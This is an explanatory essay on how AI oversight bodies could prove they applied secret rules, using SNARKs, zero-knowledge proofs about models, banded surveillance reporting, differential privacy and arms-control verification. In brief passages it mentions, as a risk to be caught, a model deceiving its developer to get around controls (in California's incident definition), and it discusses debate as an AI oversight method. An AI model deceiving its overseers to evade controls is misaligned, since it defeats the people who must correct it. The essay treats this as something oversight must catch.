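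A body could use a proof system that is complete in this sense and still leave half its cases out of the log.

Ben's notes would not convince anyone else, because he could have invented the answers. An oversight body needs a proof that any citizen can check without tossing coins in front of an official.

### SNARKs and their keys

A *SNARK*, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a short proof that anyone can check at any time. The prover replaces the checker's coin tosses with a hash of everything it has sent so far, whose output it can't control. Twenty tosses would not be enough, because a cheating prover could retry in private until the results let a false proof pass. Designers therefore aim for a chance of success per attempt closer to one in 2¹⁰⁰.

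To keep the proof short, software rewrites the computation as a list of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime number. The prover encodes all the intermediate results in a polynomial and commits to it, and the verifier checks the polynomial at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the prime has 254 binary digits, the chance that a false polynomial passes one random check is less than 1 in 2²³⁰. The verifier therefore needs to see only a few values, however long the computation was.

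A setup step turns the rule into two keys. The body makes proofs with the *proving key*, and outsiders check them with the *verifying key*. A different rule needs different keys, so outsiders have to confirm that the verifying key came from the rule they expect.

Some proof systems use secret random numbers in their setup, and anyone who keeps a copy of them can forge a proof of anything. An oversight body that ran such a setup alone could forge a proof that every model had passed. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a random number and destroy it afterwards. Forgery is then possible only if all of them cheat, so a rejected developer or an opposition party would have good reason to take part.

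Other systems have a *transparent* setup, which uses only public randomness. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that STARKs, one family of these systems, have larger proofs that take longer to check, but rely only on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers. A large quantum computer could forge proofs in the popular systems that need a ceremony. An oversight body whose decisions may come before a court in 30 years would do better with a STARK, or should at least log its proofs now so that nobody can mistake a later forgery for an original.

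### Proving that a score is below a threshold

Suppose an agency runs a cyber test on which a higher score means a more dangerous model. Its secret threshold *T* is 60, and a model's secret score *S* is 52. The agency has made a cryptographic commitment to each number. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares commitments to sealed envelopes. The agency wants to prove that the score in one envelope is below the threshold in the other, without opening either.

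| | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Commitment *c*₁, logged before the test | *T* = 60 and its random number *r*₁ |
| Score | Commitment *c*₂, logged after the test | *S* = 52 and its random number *r*₂ |
| Proof | The rule, the verifying key and the proof | Every intermediate result |

The rule is a program that accepts only if all four of these checks succeed:

1. H(*r*₁ ‖ *T*) = *c*₁
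2. H(*r*₂ ‖ *S*) = *c*₂
3. *T* and *S* are whole numbers from 0 to 100.
4. *S* is less than *T*.

Numbers modulo a prime wrap around like the hours on a clock, so "less than" has no direct meaning for them. For the fourth check, the program therefore computes *T* − *S* − 1 and requires the prover to write the result in seven binary digits. Here the result is 7, or 0000111. If the model had scored 66, the result would have been −7, which wraps around to a number far too large for seven digits.

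The proof also has to show that the agency *knows* numbers that fit the commitments. Showing that such numbers exist is not enough, because for almost any commitment some random number would open it to a passing score, although nobody could find that number. "Of knowledge" in the SNARK's name refers to this stronger guarantee.

An outsider runs a short program on the verifying key, the two commitments and the proof, and the program outputs "accept" or "reject". The outsider also checks the log to confirm that the threshold was set before the test and that both commitments are labelled with the same test. If the output is "accept" and both log checks pass, the outsider knows that the recorded score was below a threshold fixed in advance, but not by how much.

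The decision still reveals information about the threshold. For example, a developer that knows its model scored 52 might learn from the decision that the threshold is higher. If it could submit unlimited versions and control their scores, it could halve the remaining range each time and find the threshold in about seven attempts. No proof system can prevent this, so the agency would have to limit resubmissions.

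### Rules the public cannot read

In that example the form of the rule is public and only the numbers are secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) consider agencies whose rules are secret too. They propose keeping commitments to an agency's records on a blockchain, an append-only log that many computers maintain together. With SNARKs, the public could then audit the records against the rules while both stayed hidden. Nobody could backdate a record, and the agency would have to account for deletions. In one version, an agency that broke a rule would have to pay a fee, without revealing what it had done.

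Such a proof can treat the rule as another hidden input. The agency writes the rule as a program and commits to it. The public part is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agency proves that the committed rule, run on the committed record, outputs "permitted".

Proof that a secret decision followed the rules is of little use on its own, because any decision would comply with a rule that permits everything. The NSA could have proved every day that its collection of phone records followed the surveillance court's secret interpretation of the law, and the public still would not have known what that interpretation allowed.

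The proof is more useful if someone outside the agency has read the rule. A judge or a legislative committee could privately read the rule, check it against the commitment and decide whether it was lawful. The proofs would then show that each later decision followed the text they had read. The public would know that the agency had applied the same rule to every company, but only someone who had read the rule could tell whether it exempted one of them. If the government later declassified the rule, anyone could check it against the original commitment.

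*Secret Law* (2018), a law review article, argues that secret law threatens individual liberty, thwarts democratic participation and undermines the separation of powers. A proof that a decision followed a secret rule could protect liberty only to the extent that the rule does. It could also help courts and legislators that are allowed to read the rule. It does not help voters, because they cannot debate a rule they have not seen.

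### Proofs about AI models

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so a SNARK can also prove facts about a secret model. It can show that a model with committed weights gave a particular answer, or got enough answers right on a committed test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites two systems that go further. OATH certifies that a model's decisions are fair by a chosen definition, and ZkAudit proves facts about a private model and its training data.

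Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for such audits. In their example, a bank must show that its credit scores come from a model its auditor approved, without revealing the model. The bank commits to the model and to a list of approved inputs, and proves that the committed model produced a given score from an input on the list. For a tiny model with 110 parameters, the proof took about 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer, roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. For an image-recognition model with 3.5 million parameters, the proof took about eight seconds.

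The bank could still use a different model for its ordinary customers, a problem that Scaramuzza and colleagues call the *deployment integrity gap*. An AI testing agency could likewise prove that it had applied one rule but base its decisions on another, unless the law invalidated any decision that lacked a proof.

Language models are much larger, and in 2025 proofs about them were impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If every token (roughly a word) needed its own proof, a 2,000-token answer would have taken 18 days to prove.

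The computing needed for these proofs has fallen quickly since then. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), published the same month, described a system that proves a whole reply, including the model's random choices between likely words. The table also includes measurements from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns how a model was trained.

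| Source | Model | What the proof covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | One pass through the model | 803 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Four models of 1 to 2 billion | A training check on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Solberg, on Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
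| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |

The rows differ too much in hardware and in what they prove for an exact comparison. FlashProve is also fast partly because Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Even so, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long per chip as an ordinary system to read the same text.

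Money is no longer the main obstacle to proving the results of a 1,000-question test. Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so if each question and its answer together took 4,096 tokens, an agency could prove all the results for $64 in about 26 hours on one graphics chip.

Keeping the model's weights secret is harder. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default its proof covers only one token, which would be enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for attack code written by a model. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly.

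Both systems also prove facts about a stand-in for the real model, because a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic and companies run their models on rounded decimals. The rounding can also vary from one run to the next. The stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's 86% of the time for Sable and 91% to 93% for FlashProve. A model close to a threshold might therefore pass in one version and fail in the other.

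Some methods are faster but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof about a seven-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that takes milliseconds. The faster method requires committing to the model's internal values and then revealing some of them, which a developer with a secret model might refuse to do.

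A zero-knowledge proof hides data only from whoever checks it. Whoever makes the proof needs both the model's weights and the test questions, so either the agency must hold the developer's model or the developer must see the agency's test. An enclave could hold both, but then outsiders would again have to trust the chip maker, at least to keep the weights and questions secret.

### Checks that need an expert

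A cyber test may depend on whether an attack broke into a real computer, and a decision about risk may depend on an expert's opinion. This information comes from outside the model's own computation. Chiesa and colleagues call a source of such information an *oracle*, and ask whether claims that depend on one can always have a zero-knowledge proof. In one of their examples, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the person is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a physician's judgement supports this conclusion, but has no right to see the records.

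They proved that no method works for every such claim. Their argument uses an enormous table in which each row stands for a possible secret and each column for a question about it. The oracle's answers are random zeros and ones. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. Anyone may ask the oracle about any cell but must name its row.

1. Suppose a proof method works, so that an honest prover who knows an all-zero row can convince the verifier.
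2. A cheat takes a table with no such row, picks a row at random, pretends that all its answers are zero, and follows the honest prover's method.
3. The verifier receives exactly the messages that an honest prover would have sent if the row really had been all zeros.
4. The verifier must accept the honest prover and reject the cheat, but the two cases differ only in what the oracle says about that row.
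5. The verifier therefore has to ask the oracle about the row, which requires knowing which one it is. The verifier has learned the secret.

The result holds even if the verifier works for much longer than the original computation took. It also covers *debate*, a proposed form of AI oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the argument about the table applies to the judge and the other system together.

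Zero-knowledge proofs may still exist for some claims. A physician's answers, for example, are not random, and the designer of a proof might be able to exploit their patterns. But an agency cannot assume that its case is an exception.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a general solution, in which the oracle signs its answers. The physician, for example, signs each question together with its answer. The AI system then proves that it holds signed answers that support its conclusion, without revealing the questions or the answers. The employer can check the proof quickly, using only the physician's public key. For the cyber test, the target computer could run in an enclave that signs a record of the attack.

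An AI testing agency could use signed answers for judgements that no program can make. For example, three experts could each read the file on a model and sign an opinion on whether the risk of releasing it was acceptable. The agency could then prove that at least two approved, without revealing which ones or what they had read. But the experts would have to see the evidence, so they would need clearance, just as inspectors would. The public would also have to trust them to answer honestly and keep their signing keys safe.

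In the mathematical model, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Experts may answer differently, so an agency could keep asking new ones until two approved, then prove only those two approvals. To rule this out, the agency would have to log the three experts' public keys before they read the file, and publish a proof that accounts for all three opinions.

### Vague rules, false inputs and bad rules

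A SNARK can prove that someone followed a rule only if the rule is a computation. The American executive order, for example, contains no formula for deciding whether a model is covered, so a SNARK could not prove that the NSA director's decision followed the order.

Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a rule into arithmetic. If they left out the seven-digit requirement in the example above, a score of 66 would count as below 60. Solberg tested Sable with forgeries of this kind and reports two that slightly looser checks would have accepted. Someone has to read the arithmetic to find such gaps, and that person needs clearance if the rule is secret.

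The inputs to a proof also have to be true, as with a log or an enclave. The agency can make a score harder to falsify by proving that it came from running a scoring program, which the agency committed to beforehand, on answers signed by the testing laboratory. A dishonest official would then have to get false answers signed instead of typing one false number. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that proofs move trust elsewhere instead of removing it, and here much of it moves to the laboratory. The agency also chooses which cases to prove, so the public would need to see a proof for every numbered case in the log.

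A valid proof also does not show that the rule is good. An agency could set its threshold at 100, approve almost every model, and prove each time that it had followed its rule. The agency could partly reassure outsiders by proving facts about the rule, such as that the threshold is between 50 and 70, that it has not risen since last year, or that the program never reads the developer's name. In *AUDIT*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed proofs with an adjustable level of detail for secret court surveillance orders.

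## Publishing totals and ranges

Most members of the public will judge an oversight body by the totals it publishes, such as the number of reviews or incidents in a year, rather than by checking zero-knowledge proofs. Totals are easy to produce and don't identify anyone, but whoever prepares them makes several choices that affect the impression readers get.

| Choice | Example for an AI body's incident count | How it can mislead |
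|---|---|---|
| Unit | A break-in that hit 3 companies and drew 40 reports counts as 1, 3 or 40 | The body can pick a small unit for its failures and a large one for its workload |
| Period | Month, half-year or year | A yearly total hides a sudden rise in December |
| Breakdown | By severity, sector or company | One severe incident disappears among 50 minor ones |
| Exact figure or band | 12, or "0 to 24" | Readers miss large changes inside the band |
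| Delay | One month or two years | The news comes too late to act on |
| Who certifies it | The body's own staff or an outside auditor | Staff can leave cases out |

*Banded reporting* means publishing a range instead of an exact count. American technology companies have used it for more than a decade to report secret government demands for their customers' data.

### The American bands

The FBI can send a company a *national security letter*, which demands records such as who contacted whom, without asking a judge. Agencies can also get messages themselves, usually with an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The government normally forbids the company to reveal a demand, and until 2014 even the number of demands was secret. After Edward Snowden's leaks the government let companies publish ranges, which Congress wrote into the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015. U.S. Code's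 *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives a company four options:

| Frequency | Width of band | Detail | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 1,000 | Letters, orders for content and orders for other data reported separately, with some further breakdown | None for letters, 180 days for orders |
| Twice a year | 500 | The same three categories, without the further breakdown | None for letters, 180 days for orders |
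| Twice a year | 250 | One total for everything | None |
| Once a year | 100 | One total for everything | One year |

Under each option, the company can also report how many customer accounts the demands targeted, in bands of the same width. Under the first two, it must wait 540 days before including the first order for a new kind of service, presumably to hide how soon the government began monitoring that service.

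The lowest band always starts at zero. Suppose two companies choose the third option and receive these demands:

| Half-year | Company A receives | Company B receives | A publishes | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| 2 | 0 | 95 | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| 3 | 0 | 180 | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| 4 | 0 | 249 | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| 5 | 0 | 250 | 0–249 | 250–499 |

After two years, a reader knows only that each company received between 0 and 996 demands. The number B receives has risen twentyfold, but its reports look the same as those of A, which has received none. In the fifth half-year, a single extra demand moves B into the next band. The reader then knows that B received at least 250 demands in that half-year, but the rise since the previous report could be anything from 1 to 499.

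Company reports could in principle expose a false government total. Companies report the number of national security letters they receive as a range. If the minimums of those ranges added up to more than the number the FBI said it had sent, the FBI's figure would have to be wrong. But most companies' ranges probably start at zero, so this comparison would catch only an enormous understatement.

### Twitter's lawsuit

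In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, and ranges that started at 1, such as 1–99 for each kind of demand and 1–24 for all of them together. The FBI replied that the numbers were classified, but that Twitter could say the demands affected only a tiny percentage of its users. Twitter sued that October. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it on 6 March 2023 in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), which includes the court's opinion and a concurrence.

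Twitter argued that the government was suppressing speech on a matter of public concern because of its content. It said the FBI had worried about what other companies might publish instead of properly examining the harm this report would do. It also wanted the protections the Supreme Court gave film distributors in 1965, which require a censor to go to court promptly and justify the ban. It asked that one of its lawyers, who had passed a government background check, be allowed to read the classified evidence.

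The government replied that exact figures would help terrorists and foreign spies choose how to communicate. It said a rise would suggest that the FBI had become more interested in Twitter, a breakdown would show whether the FBI was reading messages or only collecting records about them, and a zero would suggest that the service was safe to use. The government also argued that if Twitter won, other companies would publish similar figures, and adversaries could combine them to learn which services the government was watching.

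The judges applied the strictest test in free-speech law, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and held that this one passed. They found that the FBI had studied Twitter's case individually and was allowed to consider what other companies were likely to report. They declined to apply the rules for film censorship because Twitter had learned the information only by receiving confidential government demands. Judge VanDyke thought the public evidence was enough to decide the case, but the majority relied mainly on the classified evidence, which Twitter's lawyer never saw.

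Fortune (2023) quotes Judge Bress's assurance that the government cannot defeat every free-speech claim by invoking national security. Outsiders cannot tell how strong the government's case was this time. The trial judge had accepted, based on the secret declarations, that figures from 2013 would still be dangerous years later, which is the least obvious part of the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Twitter in court, called the opinion dangerous and warned that it could encourage more censorship of companies drawn into investigations against their will.

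The argument for hiding a count of zero depends on an adversary being able to move to an unwatched service. It hardly applies to an AI agency that reviewed no models in the past six months, because each developer already knows whether the agency reviewed its models. The public also has good reason to want to know that the agency was idle.

### Counting targets, phone numbers and calls

The government publishes exact figures for its own surveillance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, has issued them every year since 2014. The latest edition, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), gives three figures for the business records that the government obtained under FISA:

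| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Court orders | 8 | 3 |
| Targets | 5 | 3 |
| Identifiers | 63,260 | 268,369 |

An identifier is a phone number or email address that belongs to a target or was in contact with one. In ODNI's example, a man with three email addresses, each in contact with ten others, counts as one target and 33 identifiers. The number of targets fell by 40% in 2025, while the number of identifiers more than quadrupled. The identifier count is the better guide to how many bystanders the government swept in.

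Even a count of "targets" is hard to interpret without a definition. Under Section 702 of FISA, agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. ODNI reports 349,823 targets for 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. It counts each phone number or email address as a separate target unless the agencies know that several belong to the same target, so the total tends to overstate the number of people targeted. But a whole organisation can count as one target, and the total leaves out everyone the targets talked to.

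The gap between units was far wider in the programme that replaced the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the new rules, a court order for one target let the NSA obtain records of the target's calls and of calls made by the target's contacts. ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*, which covers 2018, shows the results:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
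|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 42 | 40 | 11 |
| Call records | 151,230,968 | 534,396,285 | 434,238,543 |

The NSA targeted only 11 people or groups that year but collected 434 million records, so an official and a critic could truthfully have cited very different numbers. ODNI shows how the records multiply with an example in which six links connect the target's phone and six others. If there are 500 calls on each link and the phone company keeps a record for both ends of a call, one target produces 6 × 500 × 2 = 6,000 records.

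The number of records therefore overstates the number of calls. The total also includes marketing calls, and duplicates from cases where two companies reported the same call. In May 2018 the NSA began deleting everything it had collected under the programme, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It then asked the companies for records again, so the 2018 total may count some calls twice. Dividing the total by 11 would not give an accurate average per target, because some of the records came from orders that the court had approved in 2017.

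The count of phone numbers is a better guide to how many people the programme affected. Between 23 May and the end of 2018, the NSA collected records involving 19,372,544 phone numbers, though these include foreign and business numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) cited this figure when it concluded that the programme was not bulk collection but still took in a large volume of records. Congress had asked for the count in 2015, but the NSA lacked the technical means to produce it until 2018. A legislature that orders a new statistic should also check that the agency's systems can produce it.

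### Counting the FBI's searches

The FBI searches part of the Section 702 data for information about Americans. For 2021 it published the total number of searches. For 2022 it switched to counting each search term once, however often its staff used it. ODNI's report for 2022 gives the results of both methods:

| December to November | Every search | Each term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
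| 2020–21 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2021–22 | 204,090 | 119,383 |

The figure for 2021–22 was 94% lower than the year before by the old method and 96% lower by the new one, so the change in method does not explain the fall, though it did make the 2021–22 figure 42% smaller. In the second half of 2021, the FBI had changed its systems so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches. The earlier year's figure was also unusually high, because one investigation of foreign hackers accounted for about 1.9 million searches in early 2021. Without those searches, the fall by the old method would be about 86%.

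The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, pointed out that the new method ignores repeated searches. If an agent looked up the same journalist every day for a year, the old method would count 365 searches and the new one would count one. The new method is better for estimating how many people the FBI looked up, and the old one is better for showing how often it searched. Neither gives an exact number of people, because one person might account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The FBI also runs searches in batches, and if a batch of 50 terms includes one American, it counts all 50 as searches about Americans.

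The choice of starting year also affects the reported trend. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet from ODNI, highlights a 94% drop in searches between 2022 and 2025, from 119,383 to 7,413. But the 2025 total was 34% higher than the 2024 total of 5,518. ODNI's annual report describes this as a slight increase.

Some of the published figures were wrong. ODNI also publishes a combined count of the search terms about Americans that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center approve or use. The total for 2018 was listed as 9,707 until 2022, when the NSA found errors in its share and the total rose to 13,892. The Justice Department reviewed the newly discovered approvals and judged them proper, but readers had relied for years on a number much too low. An outside auditor who recounted a sample of approvals might have found the mistake sooner.

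### How two totals reveal one case

The latest ODNI report may unintentionally reveal one agency's figure. According to the report, the intelligence agencies received 14,174 requests in 2025 to reveal the names of Americans whose identities they had hidden in intelligence reports. A footnote adds that the total lacks one unnamed agency's numbers, which ODNI will include next year. If no other agency's number changes, readers will be able to calculate how many requests that agency received by subtracting the old total from the new one.

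Readers can work out an unpublished figure by subtracting one published total from another, even when the totals come from different publishers. This is called *differencing*. Suppose an AI oversight body reports 12 incidents among the nine developers it supervises, and an industry association reports 11 among its members, who are eight of the nine. Readers can work out that the ninth developer had one incident. The oversight body could not prevent this by hiding small counts, as the staff of a research environment do in their own tables, because it does not control the association's figure.

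Differencing also works on bands. If a company could report "0 to 249" for each half of a year and "400 to 499" for the whole year, readers would know that each half had at least 400 − 249 = 151 demands, so the half-year bands would no longer hide whether there were any. The American law prevents this by making each company pick one of the four options.

### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* protects totals against differencing by adding a random number to each one before publication. Including or leaving out any single case can then make a given result at most e^ε times as likely. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. If ε is 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with a case as without it.

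The standard method for counts is called the *Laplace mechanism*:

1. The publisher works out the most that one case could change the total, called the *sensitivity*, Δ. For a simple count of incidents, Δ = 1.
2. It calculates the scale of the noise, b = Δ/ε.
3. It draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The height of the curve at x is e^(−|x|/b)/2b.
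4. It adds the random number to the true total and publishes the result.

Adding or removing one incident moves the curve sideways by 1. The height at any point then changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b) = e^ε, as the definition requires.

The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−t/b), so the noise stays within about 3b of zero 95% of the time. For a body with 12 incidents and ε = 0.5, b is 2, and the published figure will usually be between 6 and 18. If the industry association publishes its exact count of 11, a reader who subtracts it will usually get a number between −5 and 7, and will learn little about the ninth developer.

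| True count | Usual range if ε = 1 | Usual range if ε = 0.5 | Usual range if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 to 15 | 6 to 18 | −18 to 42 |
| 1,200 | 1,197 to 1,203 | 1,194 to 1,206 | 1,170 to 1,230 |

The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the count. At ε = 0.5, an error of 6 is trivial for a body with 1,200 incidents, but it is half the total for a body with 12. Noise distorts trends even more, because both years' figures contain it. If incidents rose from 12 to 18, the published figures would have a 6% chance of showing a fall. At ε = 0.1, the chance would be 36%.

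These figures protect a single incident, but a developer might care more about hiding whether it had any incidents at all. If one developer could have up to five, Δ is 5, and at ε = 0.5 the usual range widens to between −18 and 42. Neither the public nor the body, if it received such a figure from someone else, would learn anything useful from it.

Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If the body published the same total 100 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the results and recover the true number. Publishers therefore cap the sum of the ε values they use for the same data, and stop publishing from that data when they reach the cap.

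Noise could also help an oversight body mislead readers. Officials could draw random numbers until they got a flattering total, or publish a false total and blame the noise. To prevent this, the body could commit to a secret random number before the period ends, and an outsider could then publish a second one. A fixed program would generate the noise from the two numbers. Readers could not remove the noise without the body's number, but an inspector could open the commitment and check the total. With only 12 incidents, it may be better to publish the exact number without a breakdown and accept some risk of differencing.

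### What AI oversight bodies publish

California will soon produce one of the first official totals of AI incidents. Its frontier model law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that the office receives these reports confidentially, along with developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, exempts individual reports from public records requests but requires the office to produce an anonymised, aggregated report every year from 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) notes that this report will not reveal which models were involved.

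What the report counts will matter here too. The official listing, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, describes a report on incidents that the office has *reviewed* since the last one. A backlog of unreviewed incidents could therefore make a year with many incidents look like one with few, unless the office also publishes how many it received.

A total of zero critical safety incidents could still leave out alarming events, because the law defines such incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face in July caused no reported injuries, so it would probably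 count only if it met the deception test.

Anonymity may also be hard to maintain, because only a handful of companies build such models. If the report describes a break-in that was already in the news, readers who saw the coverage will know whose model it was. They would at least be able to check that the office had counted the break-in.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it does not require the Office to publish how many reports it receives. The Commission must, however, publish a list of the models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has published test results for some named models, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Its December 2025 report on trends drew on tests of more than 30 models, most of which it did not name.

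| Published information | What a reader can check | What the reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's incident summary | Whether reviewed incidents are becoming more common, and perhaps whether a well-known one is included | Which models were involved, and what developers failed to report |
| The EU's list of models | Whether a particular model falls under the strictest rules | Whether the Office has examined it |
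| Britain's number of tested models | Roughly how much testing the institute does | Which models it missed, and whether its findings delayed a release |

Since the American testing centre paused its reports, the best public count of activity under the American framework has come by accident from the index of withheld records, which lists 28 messages to AI labs.

### What a total can establish

Totals show the scale of an activity and, if the counting rule stays the same, whether it is growing. They can also show that nothing happened. ODNI reported that the surveillance court issued no orders in 2023 for devices that record whom a phone contacts. The government can publish that zero because it covers every company, whereas a zero from Twitter would cover only Twitter. If an AI agency repeatedly reported zeros in a column such as "models refused", legislators would have a reason to ask questions.

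Totals can't show whether a particular decision was right. Of the 14,174 requests to reveal Americans' names in 2025, the agencies approved 94% and refused fewer than 2% outright. Those figures would be consistent with a careful system in which officials rarely make bad requests, or with one in which nobody reads the requests. Canada's reviewers had to read the files to find out how many of their signals-intelligence agency's approvals lacked justification.

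Once others judge officials by a number, the officials may also start classifying incidents in ways that improve it, for example as "technical events". A body can make this harder by publishing its counting rule before the period begins. If it later changes the rule, it can publish the figure under both the old and new rules, as the FBI did. If its append-only log shows the type of each entry, anyone can compare the number of incidents in the log with the published total. A second auditor can then check a sample of the "technical events" for any that should have been counted as incidents.

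## When the overseer is an international body

If a national AI agency publishes a doubtful total, outsiders can press a legislature, a court or an inspector to investigate it. Suppose instead that rival states agree to limit some kinds of AI development and set up an international body to verify compliance. After a year, the body announces that all members kept to the limits. The member governments and their citizens want to check this, but the governments don't want to expose their own secrets.

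### Rival states and distant citizens

A government must be able to vet a cleared intermediary and punish them for a leak. No authority can clear someone to read both American and Chinese secrets, and each government would distrust an inspector whom the other had cleared. The two governments also have no court that both must obey. A state that dislikes a ruling can reject the court's jurisdiction or leave the agreement, so enforcement usually means retaliation by the other members. Secure enclaves don't solve the problem, because each side would have to trust whoever made the chip.

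Citizens can question the body only indirectly, through their own government, which can question it through a delegate. National freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover an international organisation's files, and such organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. A government that has quietly agreed with a rival to overlook a violation will not question the body on its citizens' behalf.

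### The trade-off between transparency and security

Letting inspectors see everything would settle most doubts about compliance, but states rarely allow it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might secretly arm and a rival monitors it. Leaving out the model's discount for later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

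Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheat can lose if the deal collapses, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The deal collapses if the rival detects the work. It also collapses if the work succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then learns of the weapon.

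Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If the work has a 10% chance of success, the rival needs at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the state can arm faster, so that the chance of success is 20%, the rival needs at least an 88% chance of detecting the work.

Closer monitoring also reveals things that would help in a war, such as weak points in a base's defences. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. States can therefore agree only if they can verify compliance with less access than that.

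Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

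Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

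Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to test their theory, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents were hard to satisfy because adequate inspections were so dangerous. They also consider having a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether each state complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but a state may suspect that the third party is biased or that an enemy has infiltrated it, as happened in Iraq. An international AI body would face both suspicions.

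### AI compared with weapons

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) find in *Dual Use Deception* that agreement over technology with both civilian and military uses is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is used across much of the economy. AI has both features. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a customer-service model or one that writes attack code.

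AI models are also easier to steal than weapons, because an inspector can take a model by copying its weights.

In other respects AI is easier to check. The largest data centres take months or years to build and use enormous amounts of power, so satellites can find many of them without anyone's permission. Software also allows checks that are not possible with a warhead. Two states could compare hashes to confirm that the international body had tested the same model for both, and the body could run its tests in a jointly guarded enclave. But a state could train a dangerous model in many small data centres without declaring it, and tests of the models it did declare would not reveal it.

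### The UK–Norway information barrier

An *information barrier* is a device that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passed the test. For example, a disarmament inspector might want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead. The full radiation readings could reveal the warhead's design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others build warheads.

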